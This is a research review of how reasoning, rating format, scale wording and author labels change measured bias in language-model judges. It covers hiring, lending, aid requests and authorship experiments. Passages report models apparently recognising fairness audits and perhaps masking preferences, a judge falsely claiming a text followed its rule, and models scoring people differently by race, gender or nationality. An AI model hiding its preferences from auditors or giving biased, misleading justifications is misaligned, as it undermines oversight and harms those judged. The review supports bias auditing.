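| **Different answers, without thinking** | 620 | 68 |

Thinking raised the share of pairs with different answers from 1.7% to 8.6%. Without thinking, the models gave different answers in 688 pairs. Thinking removed the difference in 90% of those pairs but created one in 3,508 others. It created more differences than it removed in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

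Prompting models to reason in writing before answering had a similar effect. In a smaller repeat of the experiment with Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have no built-in thinking, this prompting created 614 differences and removed 82.

To track how the model's answers about each pair of people changed during thinking, Pan and colleagues cut each thinking text into ten equal parts. They made the model answer immediately after the first part, then after the first two parts, and so on, recording the probability of "yes" relative to "no" each time. In the pairs that thinking separated, the model's answer about one person stayed where it started, while its answer about the other moved to the opposite side. The average gap between their probabilities of "yes" grew from 0.024 without thinking to 0.835 at the end. In the pairs that thinking brought together, the answer about one person changed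 to match the answer about the other, and the gap fell from 0.143 to 0.022.

The researchers call thinking a confidence amplifier because it makes the model more certain of whichever answer it already leans towards. A small difference between the answers for two people disappears if both lean the same way, but if they lean in opposite directions, the model confidently gives two different answers. The researchers describe one such pair, from Qwen3 on the income question, in which the thinking text itself contains gendered reasoning. The result also fits Wang and colleagues' finding that explanations narrow the spread of a judge's probable scores.

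The effect on confidence was weaker in one of the smaller tests. For the COMPAS and Credit pairs to which Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers, the final gap averaged less than 0.3, so its confidence in those answers was not very high.

Thinking created more than five differences for each one it removed, but that does not by itself show that thinking makes models more prejudiced. Nearly all pairs started with the same answer, so almost any disturbance would create more differences than it removed. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 pairs start with "no" for both people and the other 20 start with different answers. If each answer then had a 10% chance of changing, independently of everything else, we would expect about 176 new differences (980 × 2 × 0.1 × 0.9) and about 4 removed (20 × 2 × 0.1 × 0.9).

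When Pan and colleagues did this calculation with the models' real rates of change, it predicted more new differences than removed ones in all nine combinations. But it predicted at least about twice as many new differences as they found, because the ratings of two nearly identical descriptions tend to change together.

Some of the new differences may therefore come from a general sensitivity to wording. Greedy decoding rules out random sampling as the cause, but changing a single word can still change a long chain of reasoning. This experiment changed only sex and race, so it can't separate that effect from a sensitivity to sex or race. An experimenter could separate the two by also changing a word with no social meaning and counting how many answers differ.

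### Why group averages miss these differences

Many fairness audits compare how often each group gets a "yes". For matched pairs, this is the same as the measured bias defined earlier. If *n*(A) is the number of pairs in which only person A gets a "yes", *n*(B) the number in which only person B does, and *N* the total number of pairs, then

measured bias = (*n*(A) − *n*(B)) / *N*

share of pairs with different answers = (*n*(A) + *n*(B)) / *N*.

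Differences in opposite directions cancel out in the first formula and add up in the second. With thinking, Qwen3 produced 344 new differences on COMPAS. In 170 of them it predicted that only the White defendant would reoffend, and in 174 that only the Non-White one would. The share of defendants whose answer depended on their stated race rose from 2.9% to 6.9%. But the gap between the two groups fell from 1.0 to 0.1 percentage points, so thinking would have appeared to make the model fairer in an audit of group averages.

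Tracking each group separately has the same problem. Suppose thinking changes the answer from "no" to "yes" for 10% of the men and 10% of the women. If the changes occur in the same pairs, no new differences appear. If they occur in different pairs, 20% of the pairs now have different answers. Each group's rate of "yes" answers is the same in both cases, so an auditor has to compare the answers within each pair to distinguish the two cases.

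Thinking widened the gap between groups in four of the nine combinations, narrowed it in four and left it unchanged in one. Pan and colleagues suggest this variation is one reason earlier studies disagreed about whether reasoning reduces bias.

### Biases that changed direction

Reporting only the size of a group gap can also hide a reversal. For QwQ on the Credit question, Pan and colleagues report a gap between men and women of 2.1 points without thinking and 2.6 points with it, but their counts of pairs show that the direction changed. Without thinking, QwQ predicted that only the man would default in 114 pairs and that only the woman would in 10. With thinking, it predicted that only the man would default in 233 pairs and that only the woman would in 365.

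The paper counts the pairs in each direction, in both modes, for QwQ and R1-Distill. The table gives the measured bias calculated from those counts, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. A positive number means more "yes" answers for men or, on COMPAS, for White defendants.

| Model and question | Bias without thinking | Bias with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ, Adult | +2.1 ± 0.5 | +0.4 ± 0.8 |
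| QwQ, COMPAS | +0.3 ± 0.2 | −3.7 ± 0.7 |
| QwQ, Credit | +2.1 ± 0.4 | −2.6 ± 1.0 |
| R1-Distill, Adult | +0.8 ± 0.4 | +0.6 ± 1.0 |
| R1-Distill, COMPAS | −0.3 ± 0.3 | −3.7 ± 1.8 |
| R1-Distill, Credit | 0.0 ± 0.1 | +1.4 ± 0.9 |

With thinking, QwQ's bias changed sign on two of the three questions. The Credit result is the stronger of the two because the bias was clearly different from zero both with and without thinking. Thinking also raised the share of people QwQ predicted would default, from 7% to 41% for men and from 5% to 43% for women.

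This is hard to reconcile with another claim in the paper, that thinking changed the model's answers at nearly the same rate for both groups, within 1.7 points. The pair counts imply that, among the people for whom QwQ first answered "no" on Credit, thinking changed the answer to "yes" for about 36% of the men and 40% of the women.

The COMPAS reversal is less convincing. Without thinking, QwQ answered "no" for both defendants in 4,981 of the 5,000 pairs, so its answers could show almost no bias. The small initial bias against White defendants comes from 15 pairs. The result may be better described as a new bias against Non-White defendants, which appeared when the model began to predict that people would reoffend. R1-Distill started with almost no bias on this question and developed one of the same size.

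The direction of the change also depended on the model. On Credit, thinking gave QwQ a bias against women, but it gave R1-Distill a small bias against men. The margins in the table reflect only which people were in the sample. Each question had only one wording, so the margins don't cover how much the results might change if the question were reworded.

The Credit result shows that a bias in judging people can reverse when a model reasons before answering, but nobody had asked QwQ to justify its answer. None of these studies shows that asking for reasons causes a reversal. The closest tests of this are those on Gemma and Llama, which reasoned because the prompt told them to, but the paper does not report which group gained in them.

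## How comparison, scale and wording change the measured bias

Besides deciding whether to ask for reasons, an evaluator decides whether the model sees one item at a time or several together, what the numbers on the scale mean, and how to word the instructions. Any of these three choices can change the measured bias even when the model writes no reasons, so an experiment on the effect of asking for reasons has to keep them fixed.

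### Rating one at a time and ranking side by side

Some audits of GPT-3.5 found that it favoured women and ethnic minorities, while others found that it penalised them. Lukk (2026) argues in *FairFund-Bench* that an audit's format can cause such disagreements.

Lukk wrote requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, using real campaigns on the fundraising site GoFundMe as a guide. The requests covered 15 situations, each in five versions that gave a different cause for the person's need, such as a layoff or a drinking problem. Only the names signalled race and gender. With four racial groups and two genders, the 75 texts became 600 requests. Lukk picked names that people in an earlier survey had rated as about equally competent and hardworking.

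Fourteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated single requests from 1 (lowest priority) to 5, ranked small sets of requests, and divided $10,000 among the people in each set. In every prompt, Lukk told the model to return only numbers, and he turned off or limited native reasoning wherever the provider allowed it. All three tasks therefore use direct formats, and written reasons do not explain the differences between their results.

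The table shows how each minority group did compared with White claimants, with 95% intervals in brackets. A positive number means the model favoured the minority group.

| Group | Rated singly (points) | Ranked side by side (positions) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) | No clear effect |
| Hispanic | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to +0.002) |
| Asian | +0.05 (0.005 to 0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

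The measured bias changed sign for Asian claimants. It probably did for Hispanic claimants too, although the interval for their ranking result just includes zero. For Black claimants, an advantage disappeared but did not become a penalty. The single ratings showed no clear effect of gender.

These effects are small. An advantage of 0.09 points amounts to one extra point in about every 11 ratings. A gap of 0.067 positions would arise if, once in every 30 sets, an Asian claimant dropped from just above a White claimant to just below. The cause of the hardship mattered far more. When the models divided the money, people whose hardship had an outside cause received $469 more on average than people who had caused their own.

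Lukk's comparison also changes two things at once. The models always rated requests one at a time and ranked them in sets, so the reversal could come from seeing other claimants or from giving ranks instead of scores. Having models rate each request while seeing the others would separate these two effects.

In the money task, the measured bias was larger when the comparison was less obvious. In "transparent" sets, the requests were identical except for the name. In "disguised" sets, each person also had a different situation, and Lukk rotated the names so that every race appeared with every situation equally often. The typical model split the money equally in all the transparent sets that varied race, but in only 2% of the disguised ones. The average gap between White claimants and the other groups rose from $36 in the transparent sets to $121 in the disguised ones. Lukk concludes that audits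 with identical candidates understate bias. That is plausible, but the gaps were averaged without regard to which group gained, so random variation adds to the average instead of cancelling out. There is also more room for random variation when models don't split the money equally.

### The same test in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators watch more closely. They took 12 résumés, 12 credit files and 12 descriptions of emergency patients, and presented each under the same 40 names that Lukk used. The five models tested were Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and the openly available Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. Each model rated every case from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked cases in sets of four. Including follow-up experiments, the study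 used 40,726 requests.

The main runs again asked for bare numbers, with native reasoning turned off for every model except Gemini, whose provider doesn't allow users to disable it. Gemini wrote an average of 327 thinking tokens per call.

Before collecting any data, Vohra and Ravikiran preregistered their main test, which measured whether the gap between Black and White job applicants differed between rating and ranking. The estimated difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.17. They also planned 36 comparisons, covering four group contrasts in three domains and three formats. With that many tests, one or two would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so they applied a standard correction. None of the 36 was significant after the correction.

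Black applicants still scored 0.047 points higher than White applicants in hiring (0.002 to 0.092) and 0.045 points higher in lending (0.016 to 0.074). Both intervals exclude zero before the correction, and both estimates are about half the size of Lukk's. In triage the difference was only 0.003. The rating advantage may well be real but smaller in these domains.

#### How large an effect the data exclude

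A test may find no bias because there is none or because the test is too imprecise to detect it. An equivalence test can help tell these cases apart. The researcher chooses a margin and assumes that the true effect is at least that large in either direction, whereas a standard test assumes no effect. The data contradict the researcher's assumption if the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely within the margin on both sides of zero.

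Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from Lukk's results: 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. The hiring ratings ruled out any effect larger than 0.084 points, just within the margin. The original 150 ranking sets were too few to rule out a gap of 0.067 positions. The researchers then added 600 more sets, and the combined data ruled out any gap above 0.052. They report this extension separately because they decided on it after seeing the original result. They did not extend the lending and triage rankings. The study could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so it could have missed a penalty of the size Lukk found.

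The ranking result is also limited because it concerns Black applicants, and Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. The 0.067 margin comes from Lukk's result for Asian claimants. For Asian job applicants, the estimated difference between rating and ranking was close to zero, but its interval ran from −0.29 to +0.24 standard deviations. The extension therefore addresses a slightly different question from the one raised by Lukk's clearest reversal.

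The researchers also planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings to test whether their analysis would find them. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 positions at 0.48 and one of 0.25 at 0.19. The estimates for gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 were close to the true values, but their intervals included zero. The method can therefore detect a bias, but not reliably one as small as those in dispute.

#### Back to the aid requests

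When the same five models judged Lukk's original requests, both effects were in the direction Lukk had reported. Black claimants gained 0.193 points in ratings, and Asian claimants lost 0.064 positions in rankings, close to the published 0.067. But both intervals included zero (−0.133 to +0.544 and −0.173 to +0.044), so this is not a replication. The matching directions make it more likely that something about the aid requests produces the reversal, but they don't show what.

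Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that the ranking rules could also have contributed. They let models give equal ranks, while Lukk required a strict order, which forces a model to rank identical requests arbitrarily. The published figures make this an unlikely main cause. A ban on ties would matter most in the transparent sets, because models almost never tried to tie the disguised requests, and in the hiring, lending and triage experiment they tied none of the disguised sets even though they could. But Vohra and Ravikiran's recalculation of Lukk's data found a smaller Asian penalty in the transparent sets (0.050 positions) than in the disguised ones (0.075).

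In a small follow-up, the researchers reran the hiring ratings for two models with native reasoning on. The advantage for Black applicants fell from 0.075 points (0.012 to 0.138) to 0.009 (−0.071 to 0.088). The intervals overlap considerably, so the drop could be chance, and the researchers call the follow-up exploratory. If the drop is real, it would be an example of bias shrinking when a model reasons.

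### Order effects and recognised audits

The applicant listed first gained an average of 0.11 positions (0.03 to 0.18) in the disguised rankings. This is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or gender in the same rankings. The interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so the order effect may not be larger.

Even so, an effect of this size could produce a false finding. Suppose an audit lists a White applicant first in 80% of its sets and an Asian applicant first in the other 20%. White applicants would gain 0.6 × 0.11 = 0.066 positions from the order alone, about the size of Lukk's Asian penalty. Both studies avoided this by rotating the groups through the positions.

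Models can often identify a set of identical applications as a test. To study this, Vohra and Ravikiran varied whether the four applications were the same and whether the names signalled different races. In a new session, they showed the model the request it had received and asked what the request was for. One version of the question offered five possible purposes, including a test of fairness, and the other let the model answer in its own words.

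| The four applications | Sets in which the model tied them | Called a fairness test, from a list | Called a fairness test, in its own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, names of different races | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood, names of one race and gender | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different, names of different races | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different, names of one race and gender | 0% | 74% | 5% |

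The bottom row shows why the wording of the question matters. These sets contained no racial comparison, yet the models chose "fairness test" from the list 74% of the time because the list suggested that answer. When they answered in their own words, they hardly ever described the disguised sets that way. However, a model's answer about a request's purpose may differ from what influenced its judgement, and the researchers sorted the free answers with an unvalidated keyword rule.

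Lukk considers three possible explanations for the equal splitting. The models may recognise a bias test and hide their preferences, the prompts may resemble bias tests in the models' training data, or the models may simply treat equal claims equally. Lukk also argues that the equal splitting is specific to race and gender, because models rarely split money equally among transparent requests that gave different causes for the need. But the cause of someone's need is a plausible reason to give them more or less money, so those requests were not equal claims.

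The hobby comparison is a better control. Models tied those applications just as often, so the ties don't depend on race. The experiment also doesn't show that recognising a test causes the ties, because the models recognised one in exactly the sets where the applications were the same. A model that didn't recognise the test might also give four identical résumés the same rank, especially when the prompt allows ties.

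Putting both members of a matched pair in one prompt may therefore produce only ties. The measured bias would then be zero in every format, and so would the justification shift, even if the model would rate the same two people differently in separate prompts.

### Step-by-step reasoning in forced comparisons

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* tests two ways of posing a question, each with and without the model reasoning before it answers. Its main experiment used questions about gender, race and religion and ten openly available models. In the isolated format, a question was about one person or statement, such as whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher, and the model answered yes or no. In the comparative format, the model chose between two, such as Mary and James. Nothing in the question favoured either answer. The researchers collected 25 answers to each prompt and presented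 the two options in both orders.

They measured preference with a parity gap, which runs from −1 to +1, with zero meaning no preference. In a forced comparison, it is the share of answers that choose one option minus the share that choose the other. For isolated questions, let *y*₁ and *y*₂ be the shares of "yes" answers for the two options. Then

parity gap = (*y*₁ − *y*₂) / (*y*₁ + *y*₂).

The researchers average this gap over all the questions. If a model asked about each candidate separately says "yes" to hiring Mary 60% of the time and James 50% of the time, the gap is 0.10 / 1.10, or about 0.09. When forced to choose between them, the same model might pick Mary every time, giving a gap of 1. The same slight preference can therefore produce a much larger gap in the comparative format. The paper describes comparison as a catalyst for latent discrimination, but we can't tell from the gap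 alone whether the model has a hidden prejudice or a weak preference that it had to turn into a choice.

The table gives the average size of the gender gap, ignoring its direction, calculated from the published values for the ten models.

| Question set | Isolated, direct | Isolated, with reasoning | Comparison, direct | Comparison, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet: which sentence is odder? | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
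| RedditBias: which sentence is odder? | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| BBQ: who played the role described? | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| DiscrimEvalGen: who should get the benefit? | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| DecodingTrust: who wrote the toxic sentence? | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.89 |

Reasoning increased the average gap in forced comparisons on all five question sets, but it made almost no difference on three of the sets when the questions were isolated. The clearest exception was toxic sentences, where most models showed a significant change on isolated questions too.

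Comparison had much less effect when the model did not also reason. In the direct format, the gaps for StereoSet, RedditBias and the toxic sentences were about as large for isolated questions as for comparisons, or slightly larger.

Position bias may explain this. A model that always picks the first option chooses each person half the time across both orders, so its parity gap is zero. If a model relies on position when it has to answer immediately but considers the content when it reasons, reasoning will reveal a preference that position bias had hidden. This would fit the finding, described earlier, that thinking made Qwen3's verdicts more consistent when the answers swapped places. The prompt wording may also have contributed, because the direct version left out the instruction to reason and added "My answer would be:" at the end.

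#### Looking for changes of sign

For gender, the comparative gap had a different sign with and without reasoning in four of the 50 combinations of model and question set. All four were close to zero without reasoning:

| Model and question set | Direct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4, RedditBias | −0.03 | +0.72 |
| Qwen3-30B, RedditBias | −0.02 | +0.68 |
| gpt-oss-120B, DiscrimEvalGen | −0.01 | +0.10 |
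| gpt-oss-120B, DecodingTrust | −0.03 | +0.85 |

These are better described as new biases than as reversals, because the models had almost no preference when they answered directly and usually had a strong one after reasoning.

The favoured group depended on the question. Models more often gave the benefit to women in DiscrimEvalGen and blamed men for the toxic sentences, while their answers in the other three sets followed stereotypes. Reasoning strengthened whichever preference a question brought out. Pan and colleagues similarly found that thinking amplified a model's initial leaning.

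#### Letting the model decline

The models showed strong preferences in these comparisons, unlike the ties and equal splits in the other two studies, partly because they could not declare a tie. When the researchers added "Prefer not to answer" as a third option, nine of the ten models chose it at least 83% of the time on DiscrimEvalGen, and all ten chose it at least 80% of the time on BBQ. Among the remaining answers, the preferences usually persisted, although they weakened in most models on BBQ. A low rate of definite answers is therefore poor evidence that those answers are fair.

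Asking a model to choose at random did not reliably help either. On DiscrimEvalGen, Llama 3.1 70B's gap was 0.77 under the ordinary instructions and 0.72 under instructions to answer randomly. Other models came closer to chance. For example, gpt-oss-120B's gap on StereoSet fell from 0.65 to 0.03.

The isolated and comparative formats no longer differed when the question contained enough information to identify a correct answer. Applications from equally qualified people don't contain enough information to show who is better. But asking for a two- or three-sentence justification had little average effect on the résumé comparisons described earlier, so the large increases here may not carry over to detailed applications.

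### Reversing or relabelling the scale

Changing only the meaning of the numbers on a rating scale can also change a judge's ratings. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, had seven judges score answers and summaries on an ordinary scale and on a reversed one, where 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor. The prompts required the judges to justify each score before giving it. The reversed scores were then subtracted from 6, so a judge that follows the written meaning of the scale should end up with the same score both times.

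Judges' scores vary even when nothing changes, so Kim and colleagues ran the ordinary version twice for comparison. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 4 31B repeated its own score 97.7% of the time, but its ordinary and reversed scores agreed only 80.8% of the time, so the reversal lowered agreement by about 17 percentage points. GPT-5.4's ordinary and reversed scores agreed at a similar rate, 81.9%, but it repeated its own score only 86.2% of the time, so the reversal lowered its agreement by about 4 points. For GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, agreement fell by 25 points.

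Across seven judges and five sets of material, the reversal lowered agreement by more than ordinary variation in 34 of 35 cases, and by more than two percentage points in 30. Agreement tended to fall more for ratings of broad qualities, such as coherence, than for ratings of whether a summary matched its source.

None of this shows which group would gain from a reversed scale. A general liking for high numbers would cancel out of the measured bias, as a general change in severity does. The outcome is different if the judge sometimes overlooks the reversal. Suppose that it prints the number it would have used on the ordinary scale with probability *q*. After conversion, those scores run backwards, so the measured bias becomes

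(1 − *q*) × *b* − *q* × *b* = (1 − 2*q*) × *b*,

where *b* is the bias on the ordinary scale. If the judge overlooks the reversal 10% of the time, a bias of 0.2 shrinks to 0.16. If it does so more than half the time, the bias changes sign, although the judge's preference is the same as before. A reversal of bias between two scales could therefore be a reading error.

Averaging the scores from the ordinary and reversed scales brought the judges slightly closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 cases. But averaging any two runs reduces noise, so Kim and colleagues compared this method with averaging two ordinary runs and with averaging two reversed runs, for four judges and five sets of material. The mixed average did not clearly beat both same-scale averages in any of the 20 cases.

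#### Rubric order, labels and sample answers

The earlier experiment by Li and colleagues kept the meaning of the scores but changed how the prompt presented them. They tried reordering the marking criteria, replacing the numbers 1 to 5 with letter grades or Roman numerals, and adding a sample answer worth 5 points. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, wrote feedback before each score. The table shows the percentage of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 answers to varied tasks.

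| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria listed from 5 down to 1 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 46.2 |
| Criteria in random order | 22.6 | 30.9 | 34.9 |
| Letter grades | 18.2 | 19.9 | 30.5 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5 | 19.5 | 33.0 |
| Sample answer worth 5 points | 45.5 | 39.0 | 36.5 |

Unlike the other changes, the sample answer gives the judge new information about the task. It also tended to make the scores more accurate. Sample answers worth 1 to 4 points pulled the scores of DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen judges towards the same number.

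Unlike Kim and colleagues, Li and colleagues did not subtract the changes that occur when the same prompt is run twice. In the scale-reversal experiment, judges repeated between 64% and 98% of their scores exactly when given the same prompt again, depending on the model and material. Some of the changes in the table are therefore probably ordinary variation between runs, and the differences between models may partly reflect how stable each model's scores are.

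A change of format can also alter many of a judge's scores without making it less accurate, so someone who checked only its agreement with human ratings would hardly notice the change. When the criteria ran from 5 down to 1, the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human ratings rose slightly, from 0.567 to 0.584. With letter grades it was 0.563.

#### Rewording the instructions

Vohra and Ravikiran also reworded their hiring instructions in two ways that kept the meaning, and found little effect on the racial gap. With one version, résumés under Black names scored an average of 3.01 and those under White names 3.43, but the Black names in this smaller experiment were on weaker résumés. Those résumés also scored lower with the original instructions (2.96 against 3.39). When the researchers compared the same résumés, the effect of the wording on the gap was −0.01, with an interval from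 −0.07 to +0.06. A repeat with the names properly balanced gave the same result.

Lukk also tried less neutral changes. One version of the aid prompt told the models to consider who would benefit most, and another told them to consider who most deserved support. On disguised requests, the typical extra amount for people whose hardship had an outside cause, rather than one of their own making, rose from $165 to $280 with the first version and $381 with the second. Both versions widened the gap, but they also gave the models a new standard to apply. A request for reasons could do the same if it mentions particular qualities, such as "explain how deserving this person is".

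### Which effects other studies have confirmed

The best-supported finding is that presentation changes individual scores. Kim et al. and Li et al. both found this, using different judges and different prompt changes, and Kim et al. also allowed for random variation. Neither study used matched pairs of people, so their results don't show that reversing a scale or using new labels changes racial or gender bias.

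Experiments also largely agree that models treat visibly identical candidates equally when the format allows it. Models split money equally in some experiments, and different models gave equal ranks in others. The explanation is still disputed, because the hobby comparison undermines the claim that models do this only for race and gender. Order effects also have independent support. GPT-4o favoured answers near the top of a list in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, and the newer models favoured the first applicant.

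The reversal between rating and ranking is the most disputed result. It appeared in one set of aid requests, where results from the five newer models were in the same direction but did not confirm it. The hiring data rule out a ranking penalty as large as the published one for Black applicants but are inconclusive for Asian applicants. The lending and triage rankings are too imprecise to resolve the dispute. The advantage for Black applicants in single ratings has somewhat more support, because the hiring and lending estimates also favored them.

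Only one research team has found that reasoning strengthens preferences in forced comparisons, though it tested many models and question sets. This is also the only result here from a large-scale comparison of answers with and without written reasoning. Lukk told every model to leave out explanations, as did Vohra and Ravikiran, so neither experiment shows whether asking for reasons would remove the difference between rating and ranking or increase it.

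## Ratings of texts and code when the author is named

Texts make cleaner matched pairs than descriptions of people. To change a person's sex or race, a researcher has to edit the description that the judge reads, but a text's stated author can be changed without changing a word of the text. Any difference in scores then comes from the label or from ordinary variation between runs.

### Filenames and bare scores

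Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, measured how author labels affect direct scores. He took four documents he had written and gave each one six filenames. One was neutral, two contained a human name ("Sergey" or "Chen") and three contained the name of an AI system (ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini). Three judges rated the quality of the writing from 0 to 10, and the prompt told them to return only the number. Popov neither requested nor recorded any reasoning. Each judge scored each combination of document and filename 152 times, for a total of 10,944 scores.

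The table shows the own-label effect, which is the average score under the name of the judge's own family minus the average under the two rival names.

| Document | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assignment | +0.03 | −0.09 | +0.07 |
| Book extract | −0.14 | −0.56 | +0.04 |
| Chess article | −0.02 | −0.49 | +0.03 |
| Exam answer | −0.01 | +0.75 | +0.05 |
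| All four | −0.04 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

When the filename credited Claude, Sonnet marked the book extract down by 0.56 and the exam answer up by 0.75. The standard errors were about 0.03 or less, so neither result is noise. The sign of a label bias can therefore change from one document to the next even when the model isn't asked for reasons. If an experimenter collected direct scores for the exam answer and justified scores for the book extract, justification would appear to shift the bias by −0.56 − 0.75 = −1.31, even if asking for reasons had no effect.

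Sonnet's average of −0.10 describes only one of the four documents well, the teaching assignment. Popov's margin of error for that average is about ±0.04, but it reflects only the variation between repeated runs on the same four texts. Treating the four as a sample of all the documents Sonnet might judge gives a margin of nearly ±1 point.

The scores were also coarse, with three values (3.5, 4.5 and 5.8) making up 76% of Sonnet's replies. An average effect of −0.5 may therefore mean that half the replies dropped from 4.5 to 3.5 while the rest stayed the same. As in the earlier example with two kinds of reasons, the label changes how often each outcome occurs.

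The measured bias also depends on the comparison. Sonnet seems to have rewarded documents for having any named author, rather than an AI author in particular. It scored the AI-labelled versions 0.12 points above the average of the neutral and "Sergey" versions, but Popov's other estimates imply that the AI-labelled and "Sergey" versions scored the same, both about 0.25 points above the versions with the neutral filename.

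A small follow-up came closer to a reversal between formats. The service that Popov used strips the names from uploaded files, so he had put the filename in the prompt next to the text. With this method, Sonnet gave the exam answer an average of 3.56 when the filename was neutral and 4.25 when it included "Claude", a difference of +0.69. When another Claude model passed the text to Sonnet, the averages were 5.57 and 5.58 (+0.01), and when Sonnet opened the text as an uploaded file, they were 4.77 and 4.49 (−0.28). Only the way the text reached Sonnet had changed. This is one model and one document, but it shows that the effect of switching software could easily be mistaken for an effect of asking for reasons.

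Popov then repeated the experiment on 90 texts written by language models and found that label effects still differed between documents, so the differences weren't peculiar to his first four. About 64% of the variance in GPT-6.1 Sol's label effects was common to all the texts, compared with 63% for Gemini 4 Argon and only 18% for Sonnet. The rest depended on the particular text. All three judges scored texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower with AI labels than with human names.

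### Stories by people and by machines

The preference for human authors is much easier to see when a judge has to choose between two texts. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They picked 30 of the exercises in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Thirteen models and 556 people then chose which of the two passages better matched the named style. Some saw no author labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw swapped ones.

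| Who chose | AI passage chosen, no labels (%) | Correct labels (%) | Swapped labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 49.4 | 29.8 | 64.1 |
| People | 55.3 | 47.8 | 61.5 |

Swapping the labels made the models choose the AI passage 34.3 percentage points more often, and people 13.7 points more often. All 13 models favoured the human label. They behaved much the same when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain the preference.

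Haverals and Martin conclude that the bias is 2.5 times as strong in models as in people. Unlike the people, though, the models had to explain each choice briefly after making it. The instruction to explain may have affected their choices, as it seemed to affect scores in Chiang and Lee's experiment. Without a group of models that only chose, there is no way to tell how much the instruction contributed. It can't be the whole cause of the preference for human authors, because Popov's judges also showed that preference when they returned only numbers.

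#### The same feature, praised and then criticised

The explanations changed with the labels. In a second experiment, each of 14 models compared passages by Queneau with passages written by all 14 models, which produced 5,846 pairs of explanations. In each pair, the same model discussed the same two passages, once with correct labels and once with swapped ones. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented alien vocabulary in Queneau's science fiction version when the label named Queneau, but dismissed it as excessive when the label said an AI had written the passage.

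To measure how common this was, Haverals and Martin had three language models mark which of six criteria each explanation used and which passage each criterion supported. They counted a reversal when at least two of the three models agreed that a criterion had switched from supporting one passage to supporting the other. Arguments about following the rules of the exercise reversed in 30.1% of the pairs that contained them. Arguments about vocabulary and about fit with the genre reversed about as often, and arguments about a natural voice reversed in about a quarter of pairs. The rates were lower for novelty (13.1%) and clarity (9.0%). For every criterion, 85% to 97% of the reversals favoured the passage labelled as human.

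These changes followed the choices closely. The models chose a different passage after the swap in 32.5% of pairs, and at least one criterion switched in 96% of those. When the choice stayed the same, a criterion switched only about 1% of the time. The low rates for clarity and novelty, however, suggest that a model that changed its choice often still judged the same passage to be clearer or more original.

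Most of these criteria are matters of taste, but anyone can check whether a lipogram follows its rule, which here is to avoid the letter "e". The published translation never uses the letter, while GPT-4's version uses it nine times. With correct labels, the models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 runs. With swapped labels, which presented it as the human translation, they chose it in 23 of 36, and GPT-4o mini's justification falsely claimed that it avoided the letter throughout. People chose GPT-4's version less often when the labels were swapped, in 6 of 33 cases compared with 12 of 31. The samples are small, but they suggest that the human label made the models less likely to detect a plain error or to count it against the text.

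### Statements attributed to people from different countries

An author label can also change how a judge interprets the question. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and a large Mistral model) wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 political and health topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 1, once with no stated author and nine more times with different stated authors, such as "a person from China" or "Mistral, a LLM from France". This produced 192,000 ratings.

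The prompt asked for a number followed by "a very short explanation", so every rating came with an explanation written after the score. DeepSeek Reasoner and o3-mini also reasoned before answering. The experiment collected no scores without explanations for comparison.

When no author was named, the models mostly agreed with one another's statements, with average ratings above 0.9. Naming a Chinese author lowered agreement in all four models. The drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, the only Chinese model, at 6.2 percentage points overall. On international politics, agreement fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

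One pair of answers suggests what was happening. DeepSeek gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 0.85 when the author was "a person", and its explanation dealt mainly with the argument's coherence. When the author was "a person from China", it gave the same statement 0. Its explanation was now that the statement conflicted with the One-China principle, and it wrote in its thinking text that a Chinese person would be expected to support that principle. Grok 2's rating of a statement in favour of universal public healthcare similarly fell from 0.95 to 0 when the author was "a person from the USA", and its explanation was that the statement didn't fit the American system.

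Germani and Spitale argue that the models adopt the view they expect the stated author to hold and judge the statement from that view. On this account, the bias comes more from a mismatch between author and opinion than from hostility to a nationality. The American example supports this, as does the variation between topics. On the war in Gaza, for instance, the Chinese label raised DeepSeek's agreement by 1.2 points. But the account rests largely on a few striking examples, and a model's explanation may not describe what produced its score.

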